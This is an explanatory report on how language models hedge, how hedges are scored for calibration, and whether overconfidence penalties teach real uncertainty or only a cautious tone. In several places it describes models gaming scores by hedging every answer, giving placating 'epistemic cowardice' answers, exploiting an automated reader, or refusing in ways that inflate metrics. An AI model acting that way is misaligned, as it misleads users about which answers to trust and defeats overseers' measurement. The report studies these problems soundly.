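# Verbal hedging in AI advice: do penalties for overconfidence teach models to know their limits or only to sound cautious?

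## What a hedge is and what it should tell the reader

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably", "I think" or "it may be". Human advisers hedge, and so do large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when people ask them about money, health or relationships. The companies that build these systems worry about confident errors, which can mislead a reader more than admitted doubt. Some therefore rank a confident wrong answer below a hedged wrong answer, or below no answer at all. A model trained under such a rule might learn to hedge where it is likely to be wrong, or it might learn to hedge everything. Most tests of released models have found too little hedging, so the idea that these penalties lead models to hedge everything is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

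Suppose a person with $10,000 in savings asks three advisers whether to repay a student loan early or invest the money. The first answers, "Repay the loan." The second answers, "Probably repay the loan. You are certain to save the interest, but a share fund might lose money over the next few years." The third answers, "It depends. Repaying may suit some people and investing may suit others, and there could be advantages either way."

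The flat answer is easy to act on, and it would be the best of the three if the loan's interest rate were 15%. The "probably" answer is definite about the saved interest and tentative about the fund, so the borrower can see which part to look into. The "it depends" answer would be equally true of any borrower, loan or year. No outcome could show it to be wrong, and it doesn't help the borrower decide.

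### Four meanings of "it depends"

An adviser who says "it depends" may not know the answer. A model may never have learned whether a particular lender charges a fee for early repayment, or its information may be out of date. The answer may also be something nobody knows, such as next year's share prices. OpenAI's (2025) *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists all of these as causes of uncertainty. It suggests that a model say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "it might be" when it has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong.

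The answer may instead depend on a fact that the asker has and the adviser lacks, here the interest rate on the loan. Even an adviser who understood finance perfectly could not answer without it. The adviser can usefully ask for the fact, state an assumption, or answer for each case. OpenAI wants its models to choose among these according to how bad a wrong guess would be. If asked about colleges in Rochester, it wants them to answer for the city in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters, but it wants them to ask for details before writing a Valentine's card.

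Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested what models do when such a fact is missing. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Of the 471 answers they did give, 52% were wrong, and only 27 stated an assumption or noted the missing information. The questions were mostly trivia and exam items, and the researchers had told the models to be concise, so models might ask more readily when advising someone about a loan.

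People's values also differ. Two borrowers with the same loan and the same view of the stock market can reasonably choose differently if one of them loses sleep over debt. More research wouldn't settle the choice, and "probably repay" would mislead because it suggests an uncertain fact. An adviser can describe the trade-off and let the borrower weigh it. OpenAI similarly asks its models to present an opinion as subjective instead of hedging it like an uncertain fact.

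Finally, the adviser may know enough to commit to an answer but hedge to avoid blame. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people. A model could give vague answers without any such motive if its training penalizes committed errors but not vagueness. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks why one company wants to buy another. Replying that this is hard to say and all speculation counts as a violation. In the acceptable reply, the model gives the reported reasons, marks its guesses as guesses and adds that neither company has confirmed them.

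Depending on the case, the borrower should look something up, supply the interest rate, consult their own priorities or press for a straight answer. For this reason, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a single confidence score is not enough. A model must also identify the source of its doubt, so that it says "it depends on what you meant" when the question is ambiguous and "I do not recall" when it lacks the knowledge.

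### Hedges, conditional advice and disclaimers

Researchers often call hedges epistemic markers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, use that term for both "weakeners", which are hedges, and "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedges as any words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" and "possibly". But "possibly risky" expresses doubt, while an adviser can be entirely sure that a fund is "somewhat risky". This report counts only words like "possibly" as hedges.

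Conditional advice depends on a stated fact about the case, as in "if your rate is above 6%, repay first". It need not express any doubt, since a borrower who pays 8% gets a definite instruction. Measuring caution by counting words like "if" and "depends" therefore groups some very useful advice with advice of little use.

A disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor" or "consult a professional", is about the adviser rather than the claim. OpenAI requires a short one on legal, medical and financial questions, but does not accept it as a substitute for content. OpenAI gives two example replies to a question about buying shares in a fictional company, Acme, and both decline to give direct financial advice. The acceptable reply adds that broad index funds are better for most people than single stocks, and offers to discuss the case for and against Acme. The unacceptable reply gives only the disclaimer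 and a remark about goals and risk tolerance. A disclaimer that appears on every financial answer cannot help a reader tell sound answers from mistaken ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

An adviser is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions, says "60% sure" every time, and is right on 60 of them. Its calibration is perfect, but the "60%" doesn't help a reader tell whether a particular answer is one of the 60 right ones or the 40 wrong ones.

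Now suppose a colleague answers the same 100 questions and also gets 60 right, but says "90% sure" on half of them, getting 45 right, and "30% sure" on the other half, getting 15 right. The colleague is just as well calibrated but more useful, because the reader knows which 50 answers to check. The two advisers differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The adviser who always says "60%" scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the colleague scores 0.81 out of a possible 1.

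Discrimination can also exist without calibration. If the colleague said "99%" and "80%" instead of "90%" and "30%", the AUROC would still be 0.81, although both figures would be too high. A reader who learns the adviser's habits can correct for this by mentally lowering the numbers, whereas a number that never changes gives the reader no signal to recover.

Blanket hedging means hedging at about the same rate whether or not the model is likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues point out that it can match a model's overall error rate and still be uninformative about any single answer. Abstention, or declining to answer, has the same limit. In their simulation, a model with well-calibrated confidence, an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate could reduce its errors to 5% only by also withholding 52% of its correct answers.

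### Agreement with the world and agreement with the model

Linguistic calibration compares the confidence a speaker expresses in words with the facts. Faithful calibration instead compares those words with the model's own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured it in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* by asking a model a question, asking it 20 more times, and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the original. If a model gives 1961 as Barack Obama's year of birth and half of the repeats give another year, its intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 0.5. They also estimated the original answer's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. A model is faithfully calibrated when the two numbers closely match. It falls short if it hedges a claim that it repeats every time, or flatly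 states a claim that it contradicts half the time.

An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer on every attempt, so if it states that answer without a hedge, it is faithful but mistaken. A model that wavers between two dates may state the right one with full confidence, which is accurate but unfaithful.

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues defend faithfulness as the more attainable goal, because a model need only report its own uncertainty, not detect every error. The model would still make confident mistakes, which they call "honest mistakes". But the borrower wants to know about the loan, and cares about the model's consistency only as far as consistent answers tend to be right. Consistency does predict correctness to a degree. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79, across 30 combinations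 of model and task, for a method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Faithful hedges would therefore carry information about whether an answer is true, though with many exceptions.

### How training shapes a model's wording

A model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text, and picks up the hedging habits of the people who wrote it. Developers then fine-tune this base model on example answers, which it learns to imitate. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used this stage to teach hedging. They sampled a model's answers, added hedges to reflect how much those answers varied, and trained the model on the result. The examples have to fit the model being trained. Yona and colleagues warn that pairing "I don't know" with a fact the model does know teaches it to express doubt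 about things it knows, and that a fixed set of examples becomes inaccurate as the model's knowledge changes.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores. The scores therefore reflect any preference the raters have for a confident or modest tone, as well as their judgement of the content. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a program replaces the raters and scores answers against a key, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

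A developer with an answer key has to decide how to score each outcome. Sadi and colleagues summarise an argument by Kalai and colleagues that guessing is the best policy if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A penalty for overconfidence is any reward or grade that places a confident error below a hedged error or no answer, and its effects in theory depend on the exact points. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as confident right answer, hedged right answer, no answer, hedged wrong answer and confident wrong answer. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, call the document a "north star" towards which the company keeps refining its systems. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants and weaker evidence of the rewards it uses in training. Questions like the one about the loan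 seldom have an answer key, so habits that a model learns on checkable questions would have to carry over to advice.

### Three links to test separately

The suspicion that penalties teach models only to sound cautious joins three claims, any of which could fail while the others hold.

The most direct evidence on whether penalties for overconfidence increase hedging comes from training experiments, because researchers can change the reward, keep the rest of the training the same and compare the wording. Human forecasters who face similar penalties offer a parallel. Data on ratings show the preference for plain statements that a penalty has to counteract. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in several human preference datasets chose hedged texts less often than plain ones, and that a publicly available reward model scored hedged phrases far below plain statements. If ordinary training already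 discourages hedges, some increase under a penalty may be a correction, so a higher rate of hedging is not in itself a sign of failure.

The next claim is that the added hedges do not track what the model knows. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers by comparing the hedges on right and wrong replies. Sadi and colleagues found that their five models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" consistently but in its own sense. Across 13 models, they found that different phrases reflected similar levels of confidence and that the confidence behind a given phrase shifted from task to task. Both studies examined finished models, so they show how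 weak the signal is now, but not whether a penalty strengthens or weakens it. Testing that requires comparing the same model with and without the penalty. Audits of medical and personal advice lack known answers for many of their questions, so they depend more on expert judgement.

Only studies with people can test the remaining claim, that readers are worse off. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a 50-round trivia game in which they decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answers, with 25 people in each version. When the agent's hedges matched its errors, participants decided correctly 97% of the time. In another version, the agent needlessly hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. Accuracy over those rounds was 66%, but it recovered to 98% once the hedges were reliable again. When the agent instead made five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, accuracy in the later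 rounds reached only 86%, so false confidence had the more lasting effect. But the needless hedges were few, and players could soon relearn what a hedge meant, which they could not have done if the agent had hedged every answer.

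## How hedged answers are scored against the truth

To find out whether a model hedges in the right places, researchers usually split its answer into claims, check whether each claim is right, convert the wording around it, such as "probably", into a probability, and compare the probabilities with the results. Choices at each step can make a model look better calibrated than it is. The final comparison matters most for detecting blanket hedging, because the most widely used score can give a perfect mark to a model that hedges every answer in the same way.

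### Splitting an answer and checking the claims

A reply to a trivia question usually makes one claim, but a biography or a page of advice makes dozens, some hedged and some not, so a single score for the whole text would mean little. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models for short biographies of 500 people. They used Anthropic's Claude 2 to break each biography into single claims, discard the subjective ones, and check the rest against Wikipedia passages. They then compared stated confidence with accuracy across all the remaining claims. Discarding subjective claims would not suit advice, because it would remove recommendations, such as to repay a loan, along with matters of taste.

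The splitter also has to separate the hedge from the claim. When the adviser said that a share fund might lose money over the next few years, the splitter should record the claim as "the fund will lose money" and treat "might" as a modest probability, which can be checked against results. If it leaves the hedge in, the claim becomes "the fund might lose money", which is true whatever happens, and the checker will credit the adviser with a correct statement made in full confidence.

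Imprecise content has a similar effect, because a model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by making them less specific. Band and colleagues' hedging models made more accurate claims in biographies than a model trained only for accuracy, which the researchers attributed to a higher proportion of imprecise but correct claims. For example, a model is less likely to be wrong if it writes that a man designed racing cars than if it names his team and the year he joined it.

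Checking a claim against an answer key also takes judgement, since a program that looks for identical text will mark a correct paraphrase wrong. Researchers now usually ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. In some fields the key is uncertain too. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) studied how radiologists hedge, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital. The researchers treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth, but radiologists hedge in CT reports as well. Where a CT report used a phrase like "likely", the researchers replaced the plain yes or no with the probability that the phrase meant "more likely than not".

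### Turning a phrase into a number

The oldest way to turn a hedge into a number is to ask people what probability it suggests to them. Band and colleagues used a list from the psychologist Thomas Wallsten, which puts "unlikely" at 15%, "possible" at 30%, "good chance" at 65%, "likely" and "probable" at 75%, and "almost certain" at 95%. They gave the list to Claude 2 and let it estimate values for missing phrases.

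Such averages hide much disagreement. Since the 1980s, Wallsten, David Budescu and other psychologists have found that people attach different numbers to the same phrase, and that even one person's number is imprecise. Pooling many surveys gives a stable order for 35 expressions, but the surveys differ considerably. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, found five terms that laypeople and health professionals interpreted reliably.

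Phrases also carry meanings that a number can't express, as Teigen argues. "There is some chance that the fund will recover" and "it is doubtful that the fund will recover" might both mean 20%, but the first encourages the investor to wait and the second to sell. Scoring both as 20% misses this difference.

Surveys are slow, so many researchers ask a language model to rate how sure a sentence sounds. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra for this in a 2024 paper. To check its ratings, they rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely" and compared the model's average score for each phrase with the range of numbers people had given in an online survey. The model's scores broadly agreed with the survey.

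That survey covered only 18 phrases, so Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a larger test in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four models write hedged answers to 200 factual questions, sampled 10,000 of the answers, and paid five people to rate each one from 0 to 100. On the 1,622 answers kept for testing, GPT-5 had a typical error (root mean square) of 17 points against the average human rating when it used Yona and colleagues' method, and 14 points with a simpler prompt. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of 7 points and ran in about a second.

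This test probably makes the conversion look easier than it is. Tao and colleagues discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its confidence level, which left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers who gave 100 to a plain refusal, but others presumably came from people who interpreted the phrase differently.

### Giving each phrase a range of meanings

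Wang and colleagues keep the disagreement instead of averaging it. They represent each phrase by a beta distribution, a curve that spreads weight over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and fit it to survey answers. In their example, the curve for "maybe" is centred on 0.5, with about 30% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and about 10% below 0.2, as if one reader in ten took the word to mean "very unlikely". When they calculate calibration, they count each "maybe" partly towards every confidence level, in proportion to the curve's weight there.

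Calibration scores depend on whose meanings the curves describe. Wang and colleagues tried curves from a survey of people and curves that GPT-4o had proposed for its own list of phrases. Language models scored as better calibrated with GPT-4o's list. That is an encouraging sign of the models' internal consistency, but a person reading the answer has only the human meanings to interpret it with.

A dictionary of phrases also fails when one sentence contains several hedges, as in "I think it's probably 1961, though I could be wrong". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) instead has three small language models each score the confidence of the whole sentence three times, and fits a beta distribution to the nine scores. The distribution's average shows how confident the sentence sounds, and its narrowness shows how closely the scores agree. The paper also builds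 a dictionary on this principle. It collects hedges from three commercial models and inserts each one into statements that nobody can verify, so the small models have only the wording to judge.

Yeh and colleagues then used this dictionary to correct the hedges in models' answers. Their system estimates how likely an answer is to be right, adjusts the estimate using questions with known answers, looks up five hedges close to the adjusted estimate, and has another model rewrite the answer with them. The best estimates came from agreement among 20 sampled answers. With these estimates, rewriting reduced calibration error, averaged across five models, by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. These figures need some caution because the three models that scored the dictionary also judged the rewritten answers.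 They compared these judges with human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but did not have people read the rewritten answers.

### Four ways to compare confidence with results

Once each claim has a probability and a mark of right or wrong, researchers can calculate several scores.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each:

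ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, a_b is the share of those that are right, and c_b is their average stated confidence. Zero is the best possible score. Bin width affects the score because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a speaker is right on 12 of 20 answers and says "30%" on every right answer and "90%" on every wrong one. With a separate bin for each phrase, the ECE is 0.78. With one bin for everything, average confidence is 54% and accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is only 0.06.

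**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a speaker scores best on average by stating the true probability.

**AUROC**, the measure of discrimination, can be written as a count of pairs:

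AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half of the ties) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If one researcher converts "likely" to 0.7 and another converts it to 0.8, the AUROC stays the same as long as "likely" remains above "perhaps" and below "certainly". This makes it the safest of these scores when people disagree about what a phrase means, but it cannot detect overconfidence.

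**Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG)** is Yona and colleagues' measure of faithful calibration, so it needs no answer key. For an answer with one claim:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

For a longer answer, the formula uses the average gap over the claims. A simple average over all answers would flatter a model that seldom wavers, since a model that never hedges and has an average intrinsic confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and give all ten bins equal weight:

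cMFG = average, over the ten confidence bins, of the mean faithfulness in that bin

A perfectly faithful model has a cMFG of 1. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence, but some such models would score higher. A model that always answers flatly does score 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and the gap between 1 and an evenly spread confidence averages 0.5. If a model instead hedges everything at 0.5, the gap is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25, so it would score 0.75 even though its hedges carry no information. The highest score in the 2024 study was 0.70. A cMFG above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

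### Four speakers and twenty answers

To see the differences, suppose four speakers answer the same 20 questions and get the same 12 right, but word their answers differently. The last two have the same confidence levels as the two advisers who answered 100 questions, but express them in words instead of percentages.

| Speaker's wording | ECE | Brier | AUROC | cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statements (1.0) every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
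| "Might" (0.4) every time | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| "Probably" (0.6) every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| "Very likely" (0.9) ten times, "perhaps" (0.3) ten times | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The speaker who always says "probably" is right 60% of the time, which matches the 0.6 assigned to that word, so the ECE is zero. Each of the 12 right answers adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the Brier total, and each of the 8 wrong ones adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 = 4.8, and dividing by the 20 answers gives a Brier score of 0.24.

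The speaker who uses two phrases is right nine times out of ten when saying "very likely" and three times out of ten when saying "perhaps", so the ECE is again zero. The Brier total falls to 3.0, which gives a score of 0.15. There are 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the stronger phrase in 63 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 3, and the other 30 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96 = 0.81. The cMFG column requires the further assumption that the speakers' private, or intrinsic, confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the speaker with two phrases says "very likely" when that confidence is above 0.5.

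The speaker who always says "might" understates their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Their ECE is 0.2 and their Brier score is 0.28, both worse than for the speaker who always says "probably". Both scores get worse when a blanket hedge is too weak or too strong. But if the hedge happens to match the speaker's overall accuracy, the ECE is zero, so it doesn't show that the speaker hedges every answer the same way.

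A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination:

Brier = Σ (n_b / N) × (c_b − a_b)² − Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − a)² + a × (1 − a)

Here a is the accuracy over all answers, and each bin contains answers with the same stated confidence. The first sum penalizes miscalibration, and the second rewards dividing the answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The last term depends only on how often the speaker is right. For "might" the formula gives 0.04 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.28, and for the speaker with two phrases it gives 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. A speaker who never varies the hedge gets zero for the second sum, so their score cannot fall below a × (1 − a).

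This makes a × (1 − a) a useful benchmark, because a Brier score on its own can mislead. An adviser who is right on 95% of easy questions and always says "95%" would score 0.05, far better than the speaker with two phrases, but the reader would not know which answers to check.

Wang and colleagues' results show why it is useful to compare a model's Brier score with the score it would get by stating the same confidence every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 66% of a set of science questions correctly and attached a confidence phrase from a fixed list to each answer. Its ECE was 0.06, which looks excellent. But its Brier score was 0.22, the same as it would have scored by saying "66%" every time (0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22).

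Changing a model's vocabulary does not remove this limit. On TruthfulQA, where the same model was right only a third of the time, Wang and colleagues worked out which phrases to replace and what to replace them with. The ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.04 and the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.21, just below the 0.22 of a constant hedge. The new wording matched the overall error rate much better but still did little to identify the errors. The researchers note the same limit for radiologists, who tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". Advice to choose different words can correct this, but it cannot help a radiologist tell two similar images apart.

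### Complications: vague phrases and refusals

The scores also depend on the probability the researcher assigns to each phrase. Wallsten's list puts "probable" at 75%, not 60%. With that value and the same answers and wording, the speaker who always says "probably" has an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.26, while the AUROC remains 0.5.

Using a curve for each phrase changes the ECE in a different way. Suppose a speaker says "maybe" every time and is right half the time. If "maybe" means exactly 0.5, the ECE is zero. With the curve that Wang and colleagues use as their example, the ECE is about 0.19, because many readers take "maybe" to mean something well above or below 0.5. This version of ECE penalizes the speaker for using a vague word, but would give a perfect score if the speaker said "50%" every time instead.

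Yeh and colleagues' own score gives vagueness the opposite effect. They call it Faithfulness Divergence, but it compares wording with the truth, not with the model's own confidence. The score starts from the beta distribution of the readers' impressions, with parameters α and β, and adds the true result as one more observation. It then measures how far the distribution moves:

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

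KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and α + β grows with the agreement among readers. A wrong answer that readers agree sounds confident gets a large penalty, averaging 2.93 in the researchers' test. A wrong answer that sounds fairly confident to some readers and not to others gets 0.49. A right answer that readers agree sounds doubtful gets 0.55, so a confusingly worded error gets a smaller penalty than a clearly hedged correct answer. A developer who trained a model on this score could reward muddled wording.

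Refusals need their own scoring rule because "I don't know" makes no claim. Tao and colleagues leave refusals out of the ECE and count them as zero confidence in the AUROC. Yona and colleagues leave them out entirely. This mattered little for ordinary questions, where models refused 1% of the time, but more when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty and they refused up to 10% of the time. Suppose the speaker with two phrases replaced every "perhaps" with "I don't know". Under Tao and colleagues' rules, the ECE would still be zero. If the grader marks refusals as wrong, the AUROC would rise from 0.81 to 0.95, although the reader would have lost three correct answers. Any comparison of hedging should therefore report how many questions a model declined.

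Judging a penalty for overconfidence takes more than one score. AUROC shows directly whether the hedges distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score also shows this if the reader knows the model's accuracy. ECE shows whether the hedges are too strong or too weak overall. A model that learned only to sound cautious could greatly improve its ECE without changing its AUROC.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

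These methods all start from a claim with a hedge attached. Long answers often don't fit that pattern, since a paragraph may mention three possible diagnoses, discuss two of them and put a percentage on one. Band and colleagues instead judge a text by what it leads a reader to believe. After reading it, the reader gets a related question and assigns the possible answers probabilities that add up to 100%. By their definition, a model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

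Their argument for this definition comes from decision theory. Suppose a doctor can either act on the most likely diagnosis or decline to decide at a fixed cost. If the doctor's confidence in the top diagnosis is calibrated, acting whenever the risk of error is smaller than that cost does at least as well, on average, as any other cut-off. The doctor can also work out the expected loss in advance. But this guarantee is limited, because it also holds for a doctor whose model gives a calibrated 60% for every patient, and that doctor can only act on every patient or on none.

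Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two stages. They used questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, turning each one into a request for a paragraph on the topic.

- They first taught it to express confidence at all. For each of 10,000 requests, they sampled eight paragraphs and had Claude 2 merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on the merged paragraphs.
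- They then used reinforcement learning on 40,000 other questions. The model wrote a paragraph, an automated reader made a forecast from it, and the model received a reward that depended on the probability the forecast gave to the correct answer.

The reward was:

R = ln f(correct answer) − λ × |1 − Σ f|

Here f is the probability that the reader assigns to an answer, and the sum covers all the answers that the reader found in the paragraph. In the automated reader, one model listed the possible answers and another gave each a probability, so the probabilities did not automatically add up to 1. The second term, with λ set to 5, pushed their total towards 1. Band and colleagues prove that the whole reward is a proper scoring rule whenever λ is above 1. They also penalized the model being trained for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version, to keep it from exploiting weaknesses in the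 automated reader.

The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily. If the reader assigns the correct answer a probability of 90%, the first term is −0.11. At 50% it is −0.69, and at 10% it is −2.30. The researchers floor the probability at 0.0001, where the term is −9.21.

In one of Band and colleagues' examples, the question is what Hiram Percy Maxim, inventor of the car muffler, also invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. A comparison model, trained only to give correct answers, stated flatly that it was the machine gun. The model trained on forecasts gave 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. Its best guess was also wrong, but a reader who relied on its paragraph would give the silencer a probability of 0.25, which scores −1.39 under the training reward. A reader of the flat answer would give the silencer a probability of zero, which scores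 −9.21.

Band and colleagues tested the models on new trivia questions, on quiz, science and biomedical questions from other collections, and on the biographies. Claude acted as the reader in most tests, and people did in one. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew. The table gives accuracy first and ECE second.

| Test | Trained for accuracy | Fine-tuned to express confidence | Also trained on reader forecasts |
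|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63%, 0.37 | 61%, 0.17 | 65%, 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 60%, 0.40 | 57%, 0.16 | 60%, 0.12 |
| Jeopardy! quiz questions | 64%, 0.36 | 62%, 0.16 | 66%, 0.09 |
| Science exam questions | 56%, 0.44 | 55%, 0.31 | 57%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38%, 0.62 | 39%, 0.39 | 39%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 40%, 0.60 | 44%, 0.30 | 47%, 0.27 |

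Training on forecasts reduced calibration error in every test without lowering accuracy. Most of the improvement over the comparison model came from the fine-tuning stage, and the forecast reward added a smaller gain each time. On trivia, the final model had a calibration error of 0.11, against 0.22 for GPT-4 when simply prompted for a paragraph, though GPT-4 was right much more often, at 78%. The final model was as well calibrated as the merged paragraphs, which each required eight drafts and a call to Claude.

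The gap between the first column and the others comes partly from the method. The comparison model makes no confidence statements, so Band and colleagues fixed its confidence at 100%, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. That is fair, since the human readers also took its paragraphs as fully confident. But any hedging of roughly the right strength would have lowered its ECE. A model that gave the same answers as the final one and added "65% sure" to each would have had a lower ECE than the final model on all six tests.

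Because of this danger, Band and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence. On trivia, the final model used a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy rose with them, close to the ideal line where the two are equal. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than to hedge every answer equally. Their tables give no AUROC or Brier scores, so it is harder to tell how much the reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and how much it adjusted the overall strength of the hedges. They also chose the final version of the model by its ECE on a separate set of questions.

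The model's hedging transferred only partly to harder subjects. As accuracy fell from 65% on trivia to 39% on biomedical questions, calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The model had learned to express doubt on questions like those in its training, but its hedging did not increase enough to match the drop in accuracy.

The human test gave results similar to the simulated reader's, which is reassuring. After screening, ten crowdworkers judged paragraphs on about 1,000 questions. But the researchers asked them to take the paragraphs literally and gave them examples with numerical confidence, and most of the relevant confidence statements were percentages. A phrase like "75% likely" needs little interpretation, but a model that had to say "probably" would also depend on what the reader takes the word to mean. Band and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

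## What a penalty for overconfidence rewards in theory

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so a developer can predict which habit a scoring rule will encourage by working out which habit would earn the most points. The prediction can fail, because training is noisy and models don't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. But the calculation shows that under some rules a model scores best by hedging nearly everything, and under others it gains by giving an answer it knows to be wrong.

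### Right-or-wrong grading and the price of a guess

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, argued in a 2025 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2026, that such grading rewards guessing. Suppose a model knows 600 of 1,000 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it scores about 640 and makes about 360 confident errors. If it instead says "I don't know" to those 400, it scores 600 and ranks lower.

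Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be to answer, and penalizing errors enough that it does better to abstain when its confidence is below that threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the rule as a quiz with a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t).

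With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model whose chance of being right is p then earns, on average:

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. At 80% the model gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 70% it loses 0.2, so it should answer "I don't know". A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. Examiners who deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options use the same formula with t = 0.2, the chance of guessing correctly at random.

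The model has to be told the threshold because the right behaviour depends on it. A model that is 80% sure should answer at a threshold of 0.75 and decline at 0.9. If training applied one fixed, unstated penalty, the model might learn a single level of caution and apply it both to a request for party ideas and to a question about a drug dose.

The quiz also rewards discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The speakers described earlier answered the same 20 questions and got the same 12 right, but the one who always says "probably" cannot tell which 12. At a threshold of 0.75, answering everything would score 12 − 3 × 8 = −12, so this speaker does best by declining all 20 questions and scoring zero. The speaker with two phrases can answer the ten "very likely" questions, score 9 − 3 = 6, and decline the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, the first speaker should answer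 everything, for 4 points, and the second should still answer ten, for 8. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong therefore does best by answering either everything or nothing, depending on the size of the penalty.

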